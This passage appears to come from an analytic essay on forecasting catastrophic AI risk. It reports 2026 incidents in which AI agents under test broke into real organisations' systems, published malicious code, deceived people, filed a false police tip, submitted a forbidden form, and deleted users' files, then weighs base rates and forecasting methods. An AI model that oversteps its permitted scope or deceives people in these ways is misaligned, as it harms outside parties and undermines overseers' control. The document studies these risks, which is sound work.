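OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of the runs accessed the same organisation's systems and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, malicious software published by the model ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

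The third case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In late July it ran seven models 122 times on simulated hacking exercises. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

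In the fourth case, in Australia, an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. The government opened a forensic investigation, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), and OpenAI has apologised.

More disclosures followed in the autumn. On 16 September, OpenAI reported six new safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). A week later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents and rated two of them critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). India's cybersecurity agency also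 said that models under test had broken into Indian firms' live systems and read confidential records. None of the firms had detected the intrusion, according to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Nearly all of these cases come from tests, but there are also reports from ordinary use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes reports from several developers that the model had deleted their files and databases without authorisation.

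All recorded cases so far are therefore at the bottom of the scale, where AI systems do harmful things that nobody authorised. OpenAI's agents were out of its control for some days in July, but people stopped them, so the breach doesn't meet the stricter definition of loss of control.

### A rate per run

AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2% (95% interval roughly 4 to 15%). It attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

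| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

The intervals are valid only if the runs were independent, and they weren't. AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. So the ten runs provide less information than ten independent ones would, and the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table.

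The 8.2% rate would not apply to ordinary use even if it were precise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The tasks were to break into computer systems, so an agent that attacked a real one was doing what it had been asked to do, but to a target it wasn't allowed to attack. Some agents also received faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, although others went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. If the rate did apply to ordinary use, a million everyday conversations would produce about 82,000 actions against real people and organisations, but AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

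AISI's rate doesn't even hold for other cybersecurity tests. Anthropic counted six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, a rate some 1,900 times lower. Like AISI's, Anthropic's models ran without the usual safeguards, but Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, and its total includes many kinds of test. Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model got into somebody's real systems, while AISI included failed attempts. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might have been close to zero.

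It's unclear whether the rate rises or falls as models improve. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. In simulations that AISI published in September, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. That comparison is better controlled, but it concerns a different developer's models in a simulated setting.

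### What the incident lists count

Several organisations now keep lists of incidents, and their totals differ. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that OpenAI's own reporting page listed 19 in mid-October. METR had documented 44 cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, as reported in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

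None of these totals can serve as the numerator of a base rate without substantial correction. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published about its own models. A developer that publishes more will therefore look worse than one that publishes nothing. The list also includes only the most interesting of the more than 100 cases of cheating that METR found in its own tests.

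The lists also depend on how hard people looked for incidents. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing old records after a competitor's embarrassment. Most of the incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June and were disclosed months later, so the run of announcements in September and October doesn't show that incidents were becoming more frequent. Manifold found a median delay of 70 days between an incident's first action and its disclosure, so any count for recent months is incomplete. Victims' reports do little to fill the gaps, since the victims in India and the two that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The share of incidents that come to light is unknown.

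In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, testing and use.

It is often hard to tell whether a case involved misalignment. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure, because its models believed they were in a simulation and pursued only the assigned goal. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the entry on these incidents in the OECD's monitor, describes them as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. OpenAI, by contrast, describes its models' actions at Hugging Face as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Someone counting only cases of misalignment could reasonably include the Hugging Face attack and only one of Anthropic's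 three incidents, the one in which the model continued after realising that the target was real.

Outsiders seldom get the evidence needed to settle such questions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need to know which tools the agent used, what it wrote while reasoning and how its developer trained it. Only 24% of the disclosures on Manifold's list fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

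Surveys are no substitute. Cross cites one by the security company Salt Security in which nearly half of the professionals reported a confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. The survey has the same faults as vendors' surveys of disloyal staff, and it mixes suspicions with confirmed cases.

### What near misses can show

Since 2026, sceptics can no longer reasonably dismiss the idea that AI systems might attack outsiders on their own initiative. AISI's agents deceived real people without being told to, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in one attack. This bears on the worry that copies of a model might misbehave together, since groups of agents did.

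Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from a near miss requires the chance that the near miss would have grown into one. Nuclear analysts take that figure from their risk assessments. For the code that AISI's agent submitted, the equivalent would be the chance that a maintainer would have accepted it, multiplied by the chance that the agent would then have used its new access to do something irreversible. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases but gives no figures.

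The incidents put only a loose limit on the chance that any one of them leads to a lasting loss of control. If we treat Manifold's 59 incidents, none of which did, as independent trials, the upper limit is about 5% per incident. At 5%, the chance of at least one loss of control in the next 20 incidents would be 64%. The same record would also be unsurprising if the chance per incident were one in a million.

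How far the incidents should change a forecast depends on how likely they were in a world where AI turns out to be safe. A forecaster might start with a 5% probability of catastrophe and think that incidents like these were certain to happen in any world heading for one. Her probability should then rise to about 6% if the incidents were also 80% likely in a safe world, and to about 21% if they were only 20% likely.

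Informed people seem to have been surprised, which favours the larger change. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". AISI says that its agents went further than it had anticipated. But the worst cases happened when testers had removed safeguards and asked for attacks, and a forecaster who expected capable systems to overstep in those conditions has learned less. Anthropic's own cases leave it cautiously optimistic that better controls on testing and continued work on alignment can overcome this type of risk. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

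A count of ordinary uses in which nothing went wrong would help most. The nearest thing is a summary of OpenAI's internal monitoring, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, which reports no sabotage or scheming in tens of millions of runs by coding agents. If the total were 30 million independent runs, the upper limit on the rate of such cases would be about 1 in 10 million per run, which still allows 100 cases in a billion runs. However, the runs came from a few models, and another model checked them. They also took place inside one company, on coding work, before the incidents of the summer.

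## Combining the classes into one estimate

The reference classes give probabilities of extinction from about 0.005% for known threats to 50% for the arrival of humans. A forecaster who finds more than one relevant has to decide how to weight and average them. Freitas-Groff published his calculation in enough detail for readers to see which choices matter most.

### Freitas-Groff's procedure

Freitas-Groff first converts the rates to a common time span. He does this for three spans: the first ten years of superhuman AI, the first fifty, and its whole existence. The total risk from a yearly rate grows with the span, while a rate that isn't measured over time, such as the share of products with a serious defect, stays the same.

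He then assigns weights, first to the measures within each class and then to the classes. By default he weights everything equally, but he reduces the weight of measures that largely repeat each other and occasionally raises the weight of one that seems especially convincing. He gives the most weight to newly intelligent species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes. His published averages imply shares of a little over half for species, somewhat under two-fifths for known threats, and about a tenth for the others combined.

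He then replaces each zero with the next-lowest figure in its class, because one of his two averages multiplies the figures together, and a single zero would make the whole product zero. Figures close to zero can cause the same trouble. His list of threats includes a chance of at most 1 in 10^660 a year that the vacuum of space collapses. Even with a weight of 1%, that figure would make the average about 4 million times smaller. His table shows the minimum for the class as zero, so he seems to have replaced this figure too.

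Finally, he averages the figures in two ways. For the weighted arithmetic mean, he multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. For the geometric mean of odds, he converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), raises the odds to the power of that probability's weight, multiplies the results together, and converts the product back into a probability.

Suppose two equally weighted classes give 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, 1/9 and 1/999, is about 0.0105, which is a probability of about 1%. If the lower figure were 0.001% instead, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give a probability of about 0.1%.

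The table gives his results for extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Feared inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI systems to date | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

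### Why the averages differ a hundredfold

The species class contributes about 3.5 percentage points, or about 95% of the arithmetic mean, because its 6.69% estimate has a weight of just over half. Known threats have more than a third of the weight but add almost nothing to the arithmetic mean. They lower the geometric mean a lot, however, because their odds are about a thousandth of those for species.

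Freitas-Groff also uses the geometric mean both within each class and between classes. If he had used the arithmetic mean within classes and the geometric mean only between classes, the total would have been about 0.4%. So the choice of average between classes accounts for roughly a tenfold difference, and the choice within classes accounts for the rest.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if only one of the classes describes AI correctly. If there is a 53% chance that superhuman AI will affect people as a newly intelligent species affects its neighbours, and such a species has a 6.69% chance of eliminating any given neighbour, then the risk is at least 3.5%, even if AI would pose no risk if one of the other classes turned out to be the right one.

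The geometric mean is appropriate if the rates are imperfect measurements of the same probability, each as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. Freitas-Groff follows Jaime Sevilla, who argued in 2021 for pooling forecasts this way. The argument is fairly convincing for forecasts from people who have all studied the same question, but weaker for reference classes, because a rate such as that of asteroid strikes is a good measurement of something other than AI risk. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better choice here, but adding a class with a high rate can raise it a lot, even if the class isn't very credible. For example, giving a 5% weight to the 50% loss of megafauna after humans arrived would add 2.5 percentage points.

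### Takeover, and figures that don't fit together

Freitas-Groff's priors for takeover range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. Most of these are shares of resources, so they aren't directly comparable with the probabilities of extinction.

| Period | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Takeover, arithmetic | Takeover, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 1.0% | 0.007% | 14.1% | 0.8% |
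| First fifty years | 3.75% | 0.032% | 15.7% | 25.8% |
| Ever | 5.0% | 0.13% | 33.0% | 3.3% |

The 25.8% is almost certainly a mistake, since AI can't control more in its first fifty years than it ever will. It equals the figure he gives elsewhere for the average share of the economy that AI might automate within ten years, so a spreadsheet cell may have ended up in the wrong place. Adjusting the ten-year average for the change in each class gives about 2%. The averages for takeover would then be 2% and 16% instead of 16% and 26%. His main conclusion would still hold, because the estimate for takeover would be well above the one for extinction on both kinds of average.

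His range of 5 to 60% is also narrower than his results. It roughly matches the lowest and highest class averages only if one leaves out the geometric mean for species, 0.014%.

Several other figures are inconsistent.

- For AI systems to date, the geometric mean of 0.139% is higher than the stated maximum of 0.104%, which is really the ten-year figure. The geometric mean is also higher than the arithmetic mean, because he replaced the zeros when calculating one and left them in for the other.
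- For the share of the economy that AI might automate within fifty years, the arithmetic mean of 30.5% is lower than the stated minimum of 34.3%, and every estimate in the detailed table is above 50%.
- The fifty-year average for species is 6.69% in the summary and 8.24% in the body of the paper. Using the higher figure would raise the overall arithmetic mean to about 4.6%.
- He describes the extinction priors as the chance of extinction by 2070, but the averages cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI. Those years would end by 2070 only if it had arrived by 2020.

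Apart from the one in the takeover average, these errors are small compared with the hundredfold gap between the two kinds of mean. Freitas-Groff invites readers to copy the spreadsheet and try their own weights.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another way to combine comparisons is to let people weigh them and then pool their judgements. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons.

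For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, because they could not wait until 2100 for the outcomes. They also gave prizes for persuasive arguments. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The table combines overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the results for AI. The last two rows come from a follow-up survey that only some of the participants answered.

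| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, follow-up survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, follow-up survey | 1% | 6% |

The last row is the closest to Freitas-Groff's question, because his priors assume that superhuman AI arrives. The superforecasters' 1% is between his two averages, and the experts' 6% is somewhat above both. The experts' estimate is still six times the superforecasters', so disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 explains little of the gap between the two groups.

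Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for risks with a clear historical rate. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that analysed the forecasts, puts the base rate of major natural plagues at about 25% a century, or 20% for the period up to 2100. Experts forecast 8% and superforecasters 4%, which are both reasonable if modern medicine has reduced the risk. The two groups differed most on events that had never happened, including an AI catastrophe.

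Sceptics about AI noted that researchers had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for decades, and that the internet had increased economic growth less than its enthusiasts expected. Some teams also argued that killing nearly everyone would be hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and uncontacted peoples number an estimated 10,000, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. More worried forecasters pointed out that over the last decade or so AI had often improved faster than experts predicted.

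Most of these precedents concern different steps on the way to extinction. Failed predictions are evidence about when capable AI will arrive, and the survival of remote peoples is evidence about whether a takeover would kill everyone. Neither helps estimate how likely a takeover is once capable AI exists.

### Why the debate did not close the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and other participants blamed slow written exchanges with teammates they knew only by username. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually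 interested in the subject.

The groups also differed in their backgrounds and expectations. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI came from different expectations of how powerful it would become this century. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to earlier disappointments.

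The way the organisers asked for estimates may also have influenced the answers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. A Forecasting Research Institute employee thought the question format affected tournament participants less, because many experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have discouraged forecasters from going much higher or lower.

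### How the forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

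Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
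| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now trust the experts more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four, so the evidence is much weaker. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about all technology.

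The correlations between short-range forecasting accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores don't help much in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. The scores do count against the sceptics' argument that predictions about AI are usually too optimistic.

### Bringing sceptics and worried experts together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller and more intensive debate, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who thought the risk was low, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups had to understand each other's arguments and find questions whose answers, usually available by 2030, would change their minds.

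The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't represent opinion in general. The small change in each group's median is more informative, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

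Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

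The two groups also started from different base rates. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that extinctions have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species.

Suppose a forecaster averages only two rates, 0.0054% for known extinction threats and 50% for the megafauna. She would have to give the megafauna a weight of about 40% to get 20%, but only about 0.2% to get 0.12%. The participants didn't calculate their estimates this way, but the example suggests how much their weights would have to differ, and why better data on mammoths or asteroids wouldn't settle the argument.

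The best question the groups found for 2030 was whether METR or a similar evaluator would discover that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 are roughly this kind of demonstration, though breaking into a company's systems is different from avoiding shutdown.

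### Updating from a base rate

Freitas-Groff intends his averages as a starting point and recommends adjusting them for other arguments by using odds:

new odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't).

Suppose a forecaster starts from his arithmetic mean of 3.75%, which is odds of about 0.039. She thinks incidents like those of 2026 were 90% likely in a world heading for extinction and 30% likely in a world that isn't. The evidence multiplies her odds by 3, to about 0.117, which raises her probability to about 10.5%.

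The table applies the same calculation to different priors for extinction, with factors of 3 and 10. The last column gives the factor that would raise each prior to 50%.

| Prior | Probability | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 10 | Factor needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.016% | 0.054% | about 18,500 |
| Freitas-Groff's geometric mean | 0.032% | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 3,100 |
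| Mammal predators and island birds | 0.6% | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 170 |
| Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean | 3.75% | 10.5% | 28% | about 26 |
| Categories of feared invention | 5% | 14% | 34% | 19 |
| Megafauna, averaged over great apes | 6.25% | 17% | 40% | 15 |
| Megafauna, humans alone | 50% | 75% | 91% | 1 |

The choice of prior matters more than any plausible reading of the evidence. If two people both give the evidence a factor of 10, the one who starts from known threats ends up at 0.054% and the one who starts from apes ends up at 40%. The rates for spying, fraud and rogue trading aren't in the table because they measure misconduct, not extinction.

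Evidence can also lower the estimate. If the clean record from OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents were half as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one, the 3.75% would fall to about 1.9%. Factors from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent given each outcome. Three incidents with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of 27 if they were independent in this way. If all three happened because testers had removed the same safeguards, the combined factor would be much closer to 3.

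A forecaster should also avoid counting the same consideration twice. The megafauna rate already reflects the danger of an agent more capable than its neighbours, so someone who starts from that rate shouldn't raise her estimate on the grounds that AI may become more capable than people.

New evidence may also change how much weight each class should get. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal, which makes asteroids and supernovae look like poorer comparisons for AI. Halving the weight of known threats for this reason would raise Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean from 3.75% to about 4.6% and his geometric mean from 0.032% to about 0.09%.

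All of these priors assume that superhuman AI arrives. Faster progress makes its arrival more likely, but doesn't by itself make the AI more dangerous once it is here. A forecaster who put the risk at 10.5% given arrival, and the chance of arrival at 60%, would estimate the overall risk at 6.3%.

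## The case against using reference classes here

People who disagree about weights and averages still assume that past rates can tell us something about AI. Some critics deny this and think governments should ignore any estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. Others accept such estimates but think people misuse the comparisons behind them.

### An event with no class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can derive it from past cases, derive it from a theory of how the event comes about, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

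Past cases are more useful the more closely they resemble the new one. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which an insurer can accept. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro, which in 2015 had no precedent but could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI extinction much further from any precedent. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is fair for developing it but too strong for losing control, since records of spies, traders and AI agents are some evidence of how often trusted agents misbehave.

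A good enough theory can replace past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, and no one has a comparably good theory of either.

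That leaves judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Track records can't show whom to trust, because they barely register errors about very rare events. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and suppose that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. Only one forecast in 100 is affected, and the penalty for each is small, so under the logarithmic scoring rule her average score is worse by something like

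0.01² = 0.0001 per forecast.

Luck makes individual scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, the random error in the average score is about √(0.1 ÷ N), which falls well below 0.0001 only when N is around 100 million. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion forecasts. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks ten-thousandfold, and no one could tell from her record.

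Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. Another reason is that the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the top of her range. If they had to trust one group in the tournament, they would choose the superforecasters, whose estimates were lower. The superforecasters have since had a poorer record on AI progress, which weakens the case for trusting them over the others.

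### Choosing without good probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object when a government uses such forecasts to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning open releases of AI models, because it could not justify the estimate to the people it restricts. They have no objection to the forecasts as an academic exercise. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

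Price had answered a more general form of this objection a year earlier, in response to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch the next morning. Price argues that the probabilities used in managing risk are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements, and that people have to use them when doing nothing is itself a choice.

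His principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the usual formula behind this idea:

expected loss = probability of the event × average loss if it happens.

Freitas-Groff's average for known extinction threats, 0.0054% over fifty years, is one of his lowest figures. Multiplied by eight billion people, it gives an expected loss of about 430,000 lives, not counting future generations. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling on acceptable risk. If the arrival of superhuman AI counts as one flight, a 0.0054% risk is more than 500 times that ceiling.

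Such a calculation can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is bad enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people's probability estimates for AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider those estimates baseless. Freitas-Groff thinks reference classes give a case for concern that doesn't depend on speculation about AI.

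The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He thinks AI risk should be handled as an emergency room would handle it, and expects a very strong case from anyone who wants to set the risk aside. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the court's approach, and expect anyone who wants to restrict AI to make the case for doing so. Which standard is better depends on how much would be lost by taking precautions. Postponing the Challenger launch would only have delayed NASA, while halting AI development would mean giving up far more, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that it could even increase the risk.

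A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a policy that suits a range of estimates should also work if the risk is high. This seems right, and it removes much of the argument against restrictions without undermining their preference for robust policies.

Another reader raised a problem that also affects borrowed rates. To judge how much a policy would change the risk, a government needs an estimate of the risk without it. For asteroids, that is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable to make a good product. The record of feared inventions has the same problem, because the outcomes may partly reflect precautions.

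Doing without numbers also has drawbacks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk that leave uncertainty implicit in their scenarios are hard to use for setting priorities or risk thresholds. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities help people say what they expect more precisely and reason about events with no clear reference class. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, but it makes no prediction, so someone still has to judge whether the actual risk is above that limit.

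### Draws from the same barrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objects in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* to people who cite a base rate and then treat further argument as a mistake. He does not object to assigning probabilities to unique events.

He accepts that this works in some cases. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, and they said they had finished similar work one day early in the past. A forecaster who knows these results can ask a student when she finished last time and ignore her reasons for thinking this essay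 will be different.

Yudkowsky compares the cases where base rates are known to work to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. The new case resembles the past cases as much as they resemble one another, and all of them have roughly the same causes. Nobody has experimental evidence that stopping at the base rate also works when the new case has different causes. He would rather reason directly about what a self-improving AI would do, even if this yields only vague predictions.

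None of the comparisons with animals, companies or reactors passes the barrel test. The predators in the island data were all mammals that ate birds, and they resemble one another more than an AI system resembles any of them. The record of AI systems themselves comes closest to passing, but most worries are about much more capable systems.

Freitas-Groff replies that a base rate should start the conversation. This answers the complaint about ending debate but only partly answers the complaint about causes, because a starting point from the wrong reference class may need a larger adjustment than most people would make.

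Hanson, whom Yudkowsky had criticized, answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thinks outside and inside views lie on a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features known to be useful and inside views on longer chains of inference about hidden workings. He added that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are also abstractions that leave out detail, so anyone who reasons with them should check how well they have worked for other people. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson doesn't usually try to halt conversations, but insisted that Hanson had done so in one post.

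### Reference class tennis

The same essay contains Yudkowsky's phrase "reference class tennis", for arguments in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. His example is a dispute about what will happen when AI can improve itself.

| Who chose the class | Reference class | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a commenter on LessWrong | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much will happen, since such beliefs have supposedly always been wrong |
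| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | The economy will start doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky, to show how the game works | The origins of life and of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will be badly wrong |

Hanson bases his forecast on a pattern of accelerating growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, the farming population every 860 years, and the industrial economy most recently about every 15 years. Whatever happens with AI, one of the three forecasters will be able to say afterwards that it resembled his reference class. Yudkowsky suspects that people often settle on a conclusion first and then look for a reference class that supports it.

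Freitas-Groff calls this objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of rates across many classes still gives some evidence about which estimates are reasonable. It also shows what an estimate depends on. In his data, the more weight a forecaster gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried she should be. An estimate well below 0.1% depends mainly on treating AI like asteroids and other known threats. Readers can argue about those assumptions directly.

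This is a good reply when a forecaster publishes all the classes they considered, as he did, but it doesn't help when someone presents only one. Even a published list reflects its compiler's sense of what resembles AI, and there is no complete list to check it against. The spread also doesn't show which assumption is true.

### One name for many methods

Kokotajlo, who drew lessons about AI from the conquistadors, thinks the term "outside view" has become harmful. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he has heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, starting from an intuition, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both his list of things people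 call outside views and his list of things people call inside views.

The confusion matters because the evidence for Tetlock's advice is about particular methods. A person who says that catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may be using that evidence to lend credibility to a hunch that AI risk sounds strange. Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using both terms and name the method instead. He doesn't object to reference classes, but by his definitions a handful of cases with weak similarities is an analogy, and his own three conquerors fit that description better.

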